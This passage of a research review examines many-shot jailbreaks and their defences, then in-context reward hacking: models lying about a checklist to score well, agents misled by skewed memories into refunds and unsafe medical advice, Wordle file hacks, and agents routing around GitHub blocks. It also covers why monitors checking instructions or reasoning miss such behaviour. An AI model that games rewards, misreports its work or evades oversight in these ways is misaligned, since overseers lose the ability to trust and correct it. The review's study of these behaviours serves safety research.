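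The researchers first recorded activations for harmful and harmless prompts on their own, and found the two directions along which these activations varied most. The harmful and harmless prompts occupied different regions when plotted along these directions. The researchers then put the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples and plotted the activation at its last token. With one example, the activation was still in the harmful region. With 16, it had moved completely to the harmless side, and the activations for 2, 4 and 8 examples fell in order between those two points.

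The model seems to lose track of what makes a request harmful, but part of the drift could be an effect of prompt length. The axes come from short prompts, while the later measurements come from increasingly long ones, and the experiment varied only the number of harmful examples. Crossing to the harmless side also doesn't guarantee compliance. Most attempts still failed after 32 examples, twice as many as it took to complete the drift. Qwen gave harmful answers to 39.5% of HarmBench requests in the paper's main comparison, and another test in the paper puts the rate at 22%.

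### Is this fine-tuning without training?

Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as implicit fine-tuning. On this view, a prompt with $N$ harmful examples temporarily does to the activations what training on those examples would do through the weights. Let $Z(x)$ be the activation for the request $x$, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ the training loss on example $i$, which is high when the model finds the harmful answer improbable. They approximate the shift in the activation as

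$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

The second gradient points towards weights that would make the harmful answer less likely. The minus sign reverses this direction, so the step makes the answer more likely. The first gradient converts a change in the weights into a change in the activation, and $\eta$ is the step size.

The formula is a first-order approximation, which keeps the part of the change proportional to $\eta$ and drops smaller terms. This is reasonable for tiny changes, but turning a firm refusal into compliance may not be a tiny change. In the main text, the paper still calls the model under attack "structurally isomorphic" to a fine-tuned one. The theory is described more accurately in the paper's list of limitations, as an approximation that misses some details.

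Even before the approximation, the derivation assumes that the examples act like a step of training, and it works out what such a step would do. It bases this assumption on the equivalence that Dherin and colleagues found between a context and a small adjustment to the weights. But that equivalence holds for any context, including a recipe or nonsense text, so it doesn't show that the adjustment is the one that training on the harmful answers would produce.

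The formula as it stands also doesn't predict steady drift, because it divides by $N$ and so averages the examples instead of adding them up. If every example contributes the same shift $g$, the total is $\eta g$ whether there is one example or 16. For the shift to grow, $\eta$ has to grow with $N$, and the derivation gives no reason why it should.

The most serious difficulty comes from the defence that the theory inspired. Chen and colleagues add one fixed example of a refused request to the prompt, placing it *after* the attacker's request. They explain its success by saying that it pulls the activation of the request back to where it was:

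$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x) + \Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

In these causal language models, each token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it. Text placed after the request cannot change the request's activations, so $\Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is exactly zero.

The researchers' own test of position makes the problem plain. With no defence, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 63.5% of HarmBench requests.

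| Position of the refused example | Harmful answers | Can it change the request's activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% | yes |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% | yes |
| After the request | 4.2% | no |

The example has the most effect when it comes after the request, where it can't alter the request's activations, and the least when it comes before. So the defence works, but not for the stated reason. It must act at the positions after both the request and the refusal, where the model is about to write its answer. Jiang's group similarly found that wrong examples did more harm late in a prompt than early.

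The model doesn't refuse everything, as it would if it just copied the last refusal it had seen. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's refusals rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%. The model apparently still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which suggests that the drift obscures this information along one pair of axes without removing it from the model.

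An overseer who reads activations at the last token of the request would get identical readings with and without the refused example after it, although the model complies most of the time in one case and hardly ever in the other. The overseer has to take the reading just before the answer to include everything that affects the answer.

### Long prompts without harmful examples

Task inference predicts that the content of the examples matters. Kim and colleagues tested this by filling prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful exchanges, harmless questions and answers, essays, or lorem ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use as filler. Each prompt ended with one of 50 harmful requests that models normally refuse.

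In the Llama models, harmless exchanges weakened refusals at least as much as harmful ones did. Essays weakened refusals more than harmful exchanges did in the Llama 3.1 models and the largest Qwen model, and even the mock Latin worked. Changing the number of examples while keeping the text the same length had little effect on the overall pattern. Kim and colleagues conclude that length is the main factor and that the attack exploits a general weakness in how models handle long prompts.

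This challenges the explanation so far. Harmless questions and answers might still convey the task "answer every question", including harmful ones, but essays and mock Latin don't show anyone answering questions.

However, these prompts also opened with an instruction telling the model to ignore its restrictions, which complicates the comparison. The model didn't need to infer a harmful task from the essays, because the instruction had already stated it. The experiment shows that long text of any kind can weaken a model's resistance to such an instruction. That is a failure of safety training, but not obviously a case of learning from examples.

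With an ordinary, helpful instruction instead, Kim and colleagues reported these rates of harmful answers after harmful examples:

| Model | 128 examples | 256 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 4% | 78% |

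The sudden rise in three of the models comes at about 128,000 tokens, the most they can process. Evidence that accumulated smoothly could have pushed the probability past a threshold there, but it seems at least as likely that the models break down near the edge of the context window. Kim and colleagues also confirmed that the power law can be misleading. In Llama 3.1 8B, the prepared harmful responses became steadily more probable while the rate of harmful answers stayed near zero.

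Two further results suggest that content does matter in some models. As task inference predicts, harmful examples made the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction tuning, more vulnerable, but harmless ones did not. Instruction tuning reversed the pattern. Meta, which develops Llama, had trained the 3.1 models against many-shot attacks, and this may have protected the model against harmful examples but not against the effect of prompt length alone.

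The other result comes from Gemini 1.5 Pro. At 512 examples, the success rate was 31% with varied harmful exchanges, 3% with a few repeated harmless exchanges, and less than 1% with repeated harmful ones. This fits the view that examples act as evidence, since a repeated example adds little new information, but not the view that only length matters. Kim and colleagues present the Gemini results as confirming the same vulnerability, but at these lengths the conditions rank in the reverse of the order they found in Llama.

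Both processes probably occur, in proportions that depend on the model and its training. They look very different to an overseer. A monitor that reads text should be able to flag a prompt containing hundreds of harmful exchanges, but a long set of essays looks innocent, and the only warning sign in the text may be a short instruction at the top.

### Defences

Anil and colleagues had left open whether a different kind of fine-tuning could reduce the exponent. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found one that did. (Panickssery had also worked on the original study.) They combined two defences in Llama 3.1 8B:

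- *Input cleaning* removes from the user's text the markers that tell a model who is speaking. Invented exchanges then look less like the model's own earlier answers.
- *Fine-tuning* used about 4,000 examples, including attacks that ended in an appropriate response, ordinary conversations, and number sequences to preserve in-context learning. Half of the attacks imitated an attacker trying to get around the cleaning.

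Fine-tuning greatly flattened the curve and on some datasets eliminated the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery believe it worked better than Anil's because the training data included attacks adapted to the cleaning. Without those, the model didn't generalise beyond its training set. They also caution that cleaning may help partly because a small model struggles to follow the altered exchanges, and that a stronger model might be able to follow them.

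The table compares their results with those of the defences that only add text to the prompt. Each study used its own requests and graders, so the rates are comparable only within a study.

| Study and test | Defence | Unwanted answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman and Panickssery, insults, 48 examples | Cleaning | 96–97% | 54–73% |
| | Fine-tuning | 96–97% | 0–3% |
| | Both | 96–97% | 1–2% |
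| Ackerman and Panickssery, harmful requests, 48 examples | Cleaning | 44–46% | 1% |
| | Fine-tuning | 44–46% | 2% |
| Anil and colleagues, deception, 205 examples | Refusals before the prompt | 61% | 54% |
| | Warnings before and after the prompt | 61% | 2% |
| Chen and colleagues, HarmBench, Llama 3.1 8B | Refused example after the request | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, HarmBench, GPT-4o | Refused example after the request | 10.2% | 4.5% |

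Fine-tuning had few side effects. The model did as well as before on a task it could learn only from examples, and it wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. But one grader, GPT-4, preferred the original model's replies in long friendly conversations, by 59% to 20%.

But the tests stopped at 48 examples, because the researchers kept their prompts within about 8,000 tokens. On one dataset the curve still sloped downwards after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate from that slope that attacks would begin to succeed again at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. Current models can process far more than that, so fine-tuning probably just makes attacks need many more examples, though it might stop them altogether. The researchers suggest that training on longer attacks might raise the number needed further.

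They also tried to strengthen the model by adding vectors to its activations, including some meant to mark the difference between the user's words and the model's. Every version either had too little effect or also disrupted ordinary learning from the prompt. This gives some support to Anil's worry that the attack and ordinary learning rely on the same mechanisms, though the successful fine-tuning shows that the two can be partly separated.

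The drop from 61% to 2% is the best-known figure for any of these defences. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, attributes it to a technique involving "classification and modification of the prompt". According to the full paper, the defence that achieved 2% added plain-language warnings before and after the incoming prompt, telling the model that someone might be trying to jailbreak it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well a classifier can detect such prompts. Anil and colleagues left the effect of the warnings on the model's usefulness for later study.

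Adding refusals at the start of the prompt had almost no effect in either Anil's test or Chen's. Both additions that worked put text after the request. The warnings also put text before it, but Chen's position test suggests that the later text had most of the effect. Chen's refused example kept the rate of harmful answers below about 4% in four models with up to 256 harmful examples. Attackers who knew about the defence might well do better, and Chen and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

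Automatic graders may exaggerate the size of such improvements. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that a grader looking for harmful content can't distinguish a new harmful answer from text repeated from the prompt, and a many-shot prompt contains plenty to repeat. Chen's main grader, LlamaGuard-3, looks for harmful content in this way. If it counted repeated text as success, the rates without a defence would be too high. The 2026 paper instead used StrongREJECT, a different measure of harmfulness, and still found that unmodified models became more harmful as the number of examples rose from 0 to 256, so the attack isn't merely an artefact of grading.

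### Newer models

Claude 2.0 is out of date, and developers have had more than two years to respond to the attack. In Chen's tests with 256 harmful examples and no added defence, the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to only 10.7% and 12.1% of requests.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the 2026 model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques. It also runs classifiers outside the model, and with GPT-5.6 it began using some that read activations for signs of cyber abuse.

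These are substantial improvements, but a single refusal rate doesn't show how the risk changes as examples accumulate. A model with a higher $C$ and one with a lower $\alpha$ could both refuse 91.5% of requests at one prompt length and behave quite differently at another. To distinguish them, a developer would have to report results at several example counts, ideally alongside results for harmless text of the same length.

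Robustness against one kind of harm may not carry over to others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting against a few kinds of misuse, so a model can look very robust in its system card and still produce toxic text soon after release.

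## In-context reward hacking

A many-shot jailbreak needs an attacker to write the examples, but an agent on a long job fills its own context with earlier attempts, their scores and notes on what worked. Its later attempts can then move towards whatever scored well, even if it isn't what anyone wanted.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) defines in-context reward hacking as a model's work getting rising scores from an evaluator while the work's quality, as judged by the people the evaluator stands in for, stagnates or falls. Unlike ordinary reward hacking, which develops in training, it occurs when only the context changes.

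A context full of past attempts could have this effect in two ways. It might change the task the model infers, for example from "write a good essay" to "get a high score". Or the model might have been optimizing for a high score all along, and the context only revealed an exploit that works. If the model just found a loophole, closing it should be enough, but if its task has changed, it will probably look for another.

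### Essays rewritten for a model judge

Pan's group used a single model as both judge and author. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author used the scores and suggestions to rewrite it. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications, and the model rewrote each one five times. Both roles used the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. Three paid annotators with a background in the humanities also graded each essay on that rubric, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

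With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation.

When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from what the judge had in its context, rather than from GPT-3.5 being a poor judge of essays.

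This control counts against the explanation that Pan and colleagues prefer, that the author and judge share the same blind spots and so drift towards an essay that both overrate. If so, the same model should also overrate the essay when it reads it without the earlier conversation, and it didn't. More likely, the judge switched from rating essays to rating progress. It had suggested changes and the author had made them, so a higher score was the natural continuation. In that case, the judge's inferred task changed, and the author never found an exploit in the usual sense. A simple test would be to give the judge the original essay again as the sixth draft. If the score still went up, the judge would be responding to the history and not to the text.

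The researchers also varied whether each role saw one or three earlier rounds. The gap between the judge and humans appeared when both roles saw the same number, and it was larger with three than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. It's unclear why matching the numbers should matter, since a judge that sees one earlier round gets the same kind of information however many the author sees. With only 23 essays in each condition, the result may be noise.

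GPT-4 showed a milder effect, and its human scores rose again in the later rounds. Both models are long out of date.

### Reflecting on a low score

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024) studied what happens when a model sees its score and reflects on how to improve it. It tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview) without training them on the tasks.

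In the main task, a busy user asks the model to find the checklist for an expensive training run and record in a file whether everything on it was done. Some items were not done, and these were the model's own responsibility. The user asks for "False" in that case, but the model scores 1 if it claims the list is complete and −1 otherwise. After a low score, the model writes a reflection and tries again in the same context.

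Without reflection, the models almost never lied. GPT-4o mini did so in none of 10,240 separate attempts, GPT-4o in 0.2% of attempts and o1-mini in 1.1%. With reflection, GPT-4o mini gamed the task in 2% of runs, and the other models did so in up to 97%. A run counts as gamed if any attempt in it succeeds, so some increase is inevitable. But at a 1.1% chance per attempt, a run would need more than 300 independent attempts to reach 97%.

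Reflection also led GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to game the easier tasks, for example by overrating a user's bad poetry. It never led them to tamper with the code that computes their reward. Such tampering takes several technical steps.

In the checklist task, the model can write "True" as easily as "False" from the start, so it has no technical exploit to discover. It learns from the scores that "True" is rewarded. One interpretation is that the model was aiming for a high score from the beginning and lacked only this information. Another is that each penalty for an honest answer was evidence that the task was not honest reporting, and this evidence accumulated much as examples do in Bigelow's account.

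The experiment can't separate these readings, but a small variation could. Researchers would tell a fresh model at the start that "True" scores 1 and "False" scores −1. If it wrote "True" immediately, the model in the original experiment had lacked only this information. If it wrote "False" until it had failed several times, the failures themselves changed its behaviour.

Three things limit what can be concluded from the 97%. The prompt told the models that the scoring system rewards honesty, so a penalty for an honest answer might suggest to them that the answer was mistaken. McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the models often weren't coherently deceptive. Some tried to complete the missing items, although the prompt said it was too late. Finally, the tasks reward only gaming, so the results don't show how often a model would cheat if honest work were also rewarded.

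The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on successful attempts, task by task. In two of three repetitions, the resulting model edited its own reward function on rare occasions when the attempts came from runs with reflection, but it never did so when they came from single attempts. The training runs were small, but they illustrate how fine-tuning can move a strategy from the context into the weights.

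### Past successes in memory

Some agents keep records of earlier jobs and retrieve the relevant ones for each new job. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a memory can make an agent behave badly. They wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each prompt contained three successful and three failed past interactions, followed by a new request.

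In the customer service example, refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time, while explaining the company's policy had succeeded 2% of the time. When a customer asked what the exchange policy was, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded their latest order. In the medical example, users had been furious about unnecessary trips to hospital. The model told someone who had been shot in the chest to find a comfortable place to rest and breathe deeply.

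With no memory in the prompt, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer. With it, all of them did. These are the counts from one of three runs, as graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
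| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

Human graders reached nearly the same totals. The paper's summary gives a rate above 60% for top models, including GPT-5, but GPT-5's 14 cases come to 35%.

The researchers wrote these memories by hand and made them extremely lopsided, so the experiment shows how a skewed memory affects a model, but not how often an agent would acquire one. In a second experiment, they let the memory grow naturally. An agent based on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds and answered ten test queries after every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60 and then deteriorated abruptly. Between rounds 50 and 60, according to its logs, it had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating. This pattern looks more like the discovery of a shortcut than a gradual accumulation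 of evidence, although accumulation that follows a sigmoid curve can also look sudden when the measurements are ten rounds apart.

The hand-written cases also look more like discovery than a change of task. In the service and medical examples, the prompt defines a successful interaction as one with a satisfaction score of 90 or more. The memory only adds information about which action gets that score. Gemini cited the score as its "primary directive" when explaining its advice to the gunshot victim.

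Even so, information about what works wasn't enough. In a similar gunshot case, Claude Sonnet 4 noted the poor ratings for hospital referrals but still told the user to call an ambulance. Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes trigger safety training more strongly. That explanation fits the low numbers for finance but not those for medicine. An experiment that kept the memories but deleted the definition of success would show how much of the behaviour comes from the stated goal.

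A milder instruction, to use the memories only for reference and decide independently, lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Memory can also weaken refusals even when there is no score to game. After a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote notes summarising its strategies from ordinary software repairs, its refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. This resembles Kim's finding that long harmless exchanges can weaken refusals, and it's unclear how much of the drop comes from the notes' content and how much from the extra length.

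### A supervisor for agents that train themselves

In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one possible remedy, an outside supervisor model that comments on an agent as it develops. The agents learn by self-play, in which one role proposes coding or mathematics problems, another solves them, and a program checks the answers. The supervisor, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reviews the problems, reasoning, answers and results, and points out errors and risks without giving solutions. The system then adds a summary of the supervisor's comments to the agent's system prompt for the following rounds.

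After training the agents, the researchers tested them on Shao's memory cases. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model resisted the misleading memory. The "fixed rules" column is a control in which the agent had written safety rules but no supervisor.

| Starting model | Before self-play | After self-play | With fixed rules | With ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.7 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 58.5 |
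| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1 | 36.6 | 41.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.5 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 73.2 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1 | 29.3 | 39.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 73.2 |

Self-play made five of the six models more susceptible, and ANCHOR did better than the fixed rules every time. But every score in the table is a multiple of 1/41, which suggests that the test has about 41 cases. If so, ANCHOR would have beaten the fixed rules by only one case on each of the three Coder models. Most of the evidence comes from the two Qwen3 models.

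The supervisor's guidelines also list "unnecessary freebies" as a sign of reward hacking and mention refunding a user. That is very close to what the test measures, although the training problems were about code and mathematics.

ANCHOR changes what an agent learns in training, before the memory cases, and doesn't monitor the agent's memory while it works. The results therefore suggest that better feedback in training can make a model less likely to follow a misleading memory later. They don't show whether the same supervisor would notice a harmful memory building up in a deployed agent. When the researchers removed one kind of comment at a time, removing the feedback on checked results lowered the five performance measures the most, by 14.3% on average. A customer service agent often has no such check, because its only result is the customer's rating.

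### One hack after another

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied hacks that follow earlier hacks by the same model. They had models play text games with access to a file system and hid the solution in one of the files. The software records a hack whenever the model reads that file, so the count doesn't depend on a grader's opinion.

The experiment on earlier hacks used Wordle, in which the player guesses a secret five-letter word. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 runs of ten games, with every earlier game still in the context. The models often played several games before they first opened the file, but once a model had opened it, it almost always did so again. Roth's group call hacking "addictive" and treat the repetition as a sign that the hacking is deliberate.

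The comparison behind this claim is between how often models hack overall and how often they hack after an earlier hack in the same run. Part of the difference could be a selection effect. Suppose that half of all runs involve a hack in 90% of games, that the other half do so in 2%, and that no game has any influence on the next. The overall rate is then 46%. But a run with a hack in its first game is very probably one of the prone ones, so the chance of a hack in its second game is

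$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.02^2}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.02} \approx 0.88$$

The rate nearly doubles even though the first hack had no effect. Real runs could differ in this way because the researchers pooled different models, or because some runs happened to start by exploring the files more.

Selection probably explains only part of this. In the invented example, the prone runs would nearly always hack in the first game, whereas Roth's models often started hacking in a later game and then continued. So something seems to change when a model opens the file. The obvious candidate is the model's context, which now contains the file's location and proof that the file holds the answer. In one reasoning trace that fits this explanation well, Gemini had used a file in the previous game and set out to see whether the same approach would work in the new one.

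### A transcript swap

To find out whether an earlier hack changes the task or only reveals the file, researchers could pause runs after, say, five games and replace the history with one chosen at random. Random assignment removes the selection effect, because a run's own tendencies no longer determine which history it gets. Four histories would be enough to start with:

| Earlier games in the transcript | Location of the file visible | Earlier hacks by the model |
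|---|---|---|
| Honest play, and the file never appears | no | no |
| Honest play, and a directory listing shows the file | yes | no |
| Hacks using the file | yes | yes |
| Hacks using another exploit, which no longer works | no | yes |

The histories should have the same length and number of wins, since models might also respond to those. If models hack equally often after honest play with the file visible and after earlier hacks using it, the file's location is what matters. If they hack more after the earlier hacks, the record of their own behaviour has an additional effect. More hacking after the history with the defunct exploit than after plain honest play would suggest a broader change, in which the model has inferred a task like "win by any available means" and is looking for new shortcuts.

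A transcript in which the model sees the file and leaves it alone also demonstrates restraint, which could lower the rate for reasons unrelated to discovery. Another version could avoid this by revealing the file's location in every run, but only at the start of the sixth game.

Two existing results hint at different outcomes for such an experiment. In another Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues varied how well they hid the solution. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read it every time when the prompt gave its location, and never when they had to look for it. These are the two models that never hacked in the ten-game configuration, apparently more because they didn't find the file than because they were unwilling to use it. But the models could also have taken a prompt that gave the location as permission to use the file.

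*Countdown-Code* (2026), by contrast, provides evidence that familiarity with an exploit isn't sufficient for a model to use it. In this test, models write an arithmetic expression and can cheat by tampering with the program that checks it. Two small Qwen models trained with an extra line in the prompt that hinted at the loophole, and came to exploit it nearly 100% of the time. With the line removed, they almost stopped, even though they were thoroughly familiar with the exploit by then. The prompt also had to make cheating look like part of the task.

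### How common reward hacking is now

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, collects recent figures on reward hacking of all kinds. It reports that the evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the task in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of one coding benchmark. The software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another benchmark, and judged that Claude had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out in 63% of the successful solutions.

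Rates look lower in everyday use. The research organisation Transluce looked for false claims of success and for weakened checks in real coding sessions. Both were common, but Transluce rated just under 2% of the sessions as severe. Findings differ on whether more capable models hack more. Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models, but on another benchmark more capable models hacked less.

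These figures show that reward hacking is common, but not how much of it arises in context. Training can reinforce successful cheating, so a model may already be inclined to cheat on its first attempt. Separating the effects of training and context would require hacking rates by attempt number, with and without the earlier attempts in the prompt. Rogero does describe agents that try another way of cheating when one is blocked, which resembles the behaviour in McKee-Reid's experiment. For instance, when Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, their agents looked for other commands to get around the block.

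### Why checking the written instruction doesn't help

An overseer who checked the instructions for harmful requests would find none in any of the four kinds of experiment. The instructions were to improve an essay, check a list, serve a customer or win a word game. They did not change when the hacking started, so the check would give the same result for the honest early attempts and the dishonest later ones.

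Comparing the output with the instruction works better but can also fail. The rewritten essays addressed the judge's suggestions, as the author's instructions required. A file that reads "True" is in the right format, and the reviewer has to open the checklist to see that it's false. The correct word is a legal guess in Wordle, however the player got it. In Shao's service example, the refund follows the instruction literally, because the instruction defines success as customer satisfaction. An overseer would find no mismatch between the two, and would have to notice that the company never meant to refund people for asking questions.

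Adding a prohibition to the instruction is also not enough. Roth's group found that forbidding hacks and unintended behaviour reduced hacking in all five of their models but didn't eliminate it. In METR's 2025 tests of different wordings, which Rogero reproduces, a model hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt and just as often when the prompt included "Please do not cheat." The rate was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended.

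*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in coding models during training, where prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it. The models sometimes described their own hacks as measures to prevent reward hacking, so their reasoning text could mislead an overseer who searched it for signs of compliance with the prohibition.

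## Whether a model can report the task it has inferred

The easiest way to find out which task a model has inferred is to ask it, or to read the reasoning it writes before answering. After the film and restaurant reviews, for instance, an overseer could ask what 1 and 0 mean. Either method works only if the model can put a rule into words and those words describe the rule it used to answer.

### Following a rule and stating it

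Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans tested this in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), using a dataset called ArticulateRules. Each input is a string of five words or digits, and its label is True if the string fits a simple rule, such as containing the word "lizard". The prompt contains 64 labelled strings and a note that the pattern is easy to explain in plain English. The model then labels a new string, chooses between two descriptions of the rule, or describes the rule in its own words. The table gives average accuracy on the three rules each model was best at applying.

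| Model | Labels ordinary strings | Labels altered strings | Chooses the right description | States the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-3, "Curie" version | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |

The largest GPT-3 labelled strings almost perfectly but could hardly ever state the rule, and it did no better than chance when choosing between two descriptions. The gap between labelling and stating the rule was much smaller for GPT-4, perhaps partly because of its extra training on instructions.

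A model may describe its rule accurately and still be marked wrong, because it followed a different rule that gives the same labels, such as looking for the letters "cat" anywhere in the string. Sherburn and colleagues checked for such rules in two ways. They altered the strings, for example by changing capitals, misspelling the key word or replacing it with a synonym, and tested each model on kinds of alteration that its examples had not included. They also read all 120 free descriptions from GPT-4 and the largest GPT-3, and 80 from smaller models, looking for an unintended rule that still fitted the model's labels. They found none, and every description either matched the intended rule or contradicted the examples in the prompt.

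Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the labels didn't make it better at explaining them. After the researchers trained it to score above 90% on ten rules, with both ordinary and altered strings, it stated the rule correctly in none of 200 cases. After further training on correct descriptions of other rules, it still never stated seven of the ten correctly. The model often picked out the right word but gave the wrong rule. When the rule was that the string contains "broke", it wrote that "broke" is in position 4 and not capitalised. The evidence that the model wasn't using proxies for the rules was weaker here. When the researchers left Markdown formatting out of the altered training strings, the model handled it reliably for only three of the ten rules, so for the others it may have been following something slightly different from the intended rule.

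*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) measured the gap more directly. Its items had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a hidden rule determined each item's label from at most four of them. Four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 72 billion parameters saw 100 or 200 labelled items, enough to exclude every rival rule of the same form. The models then labelled new items with 67–83% accuracy. Applying the models' stated rules to the same kind of items gave only 50–63% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

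Most of the stated rules listed nearly every attribute as relevant. For 32–39% of the items that the models had labelled correctly, the rules gave the opposite label, so they often contradicted the models' own answers. The models may have had no rule to state and instead labelled items by their resemblance to the examples. None of the four models is a reasoning model, and asking them to reason step by step did not reliably help.

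The gap between stating a rule and using it seems smaller in people than in models. In text games where players must work out hidden rules, *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) found that the rank correlation between how well players stated the rules and how efficiently they played was 0.85 for people and 0.54 for models.

### Reasoning that leaves out the pattern

A model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning might reveal an inferred task that asking the model afterward would miss. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one of their prompts, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). This pattern influenced how GPT-3.5 and other models answered new questions, but in their reasoning the models argued for the chosen option on its merits and didn't mention the pattern.

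Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran similar tests on three models trained to reason at length. In one prompt, a black square marked the correct option in every worked example and a possibly wrong option in the final question. When the square changed their answers, the Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek reasoning models acknowledged its influence in their reasoning 17%, 35% and 25% of the time, respectively. The best non-reasoning model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so 3% of the time. In another prompt, one worked example gave the wrong label for the same question the model then had to answer. Gemini acknowledged the influence of the wrong label 49% of the time, compared with 2% for the best non-reasoning model.

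Some of the cases where the answer changed and the model didn't mention the cue may be noise, since 1–5% of answers changed without any cue. Training may explain others. When Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score responses as a reward model would, it gave higher scores to those that left out the cue's influence.

Newer reasoning models do better, though unevenly. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions containing six kinds of hints, such as a user's opinion or a visual pattern. When a hint changed the answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%. These rates depend on the grader, since three automatic methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

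By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A deployer who sees only the answer therefore misses most of these acknowledgments. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Few-shot examples are usually meant to help, so a model might well use them without saying so.

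A model's reasoning may mention a cue that had no effect on its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may bring up a cue only in a final check of an answer it reached another way. The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a cue.

### Introspection or a second look at the prompt

Suppose the model correctly replies that 1 means praise. The four reviews are still in its context, so it could have worked out the rule from scratch when asked, as any other model could. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish a model that inspects its own processing from one that writes the most likely continuation.

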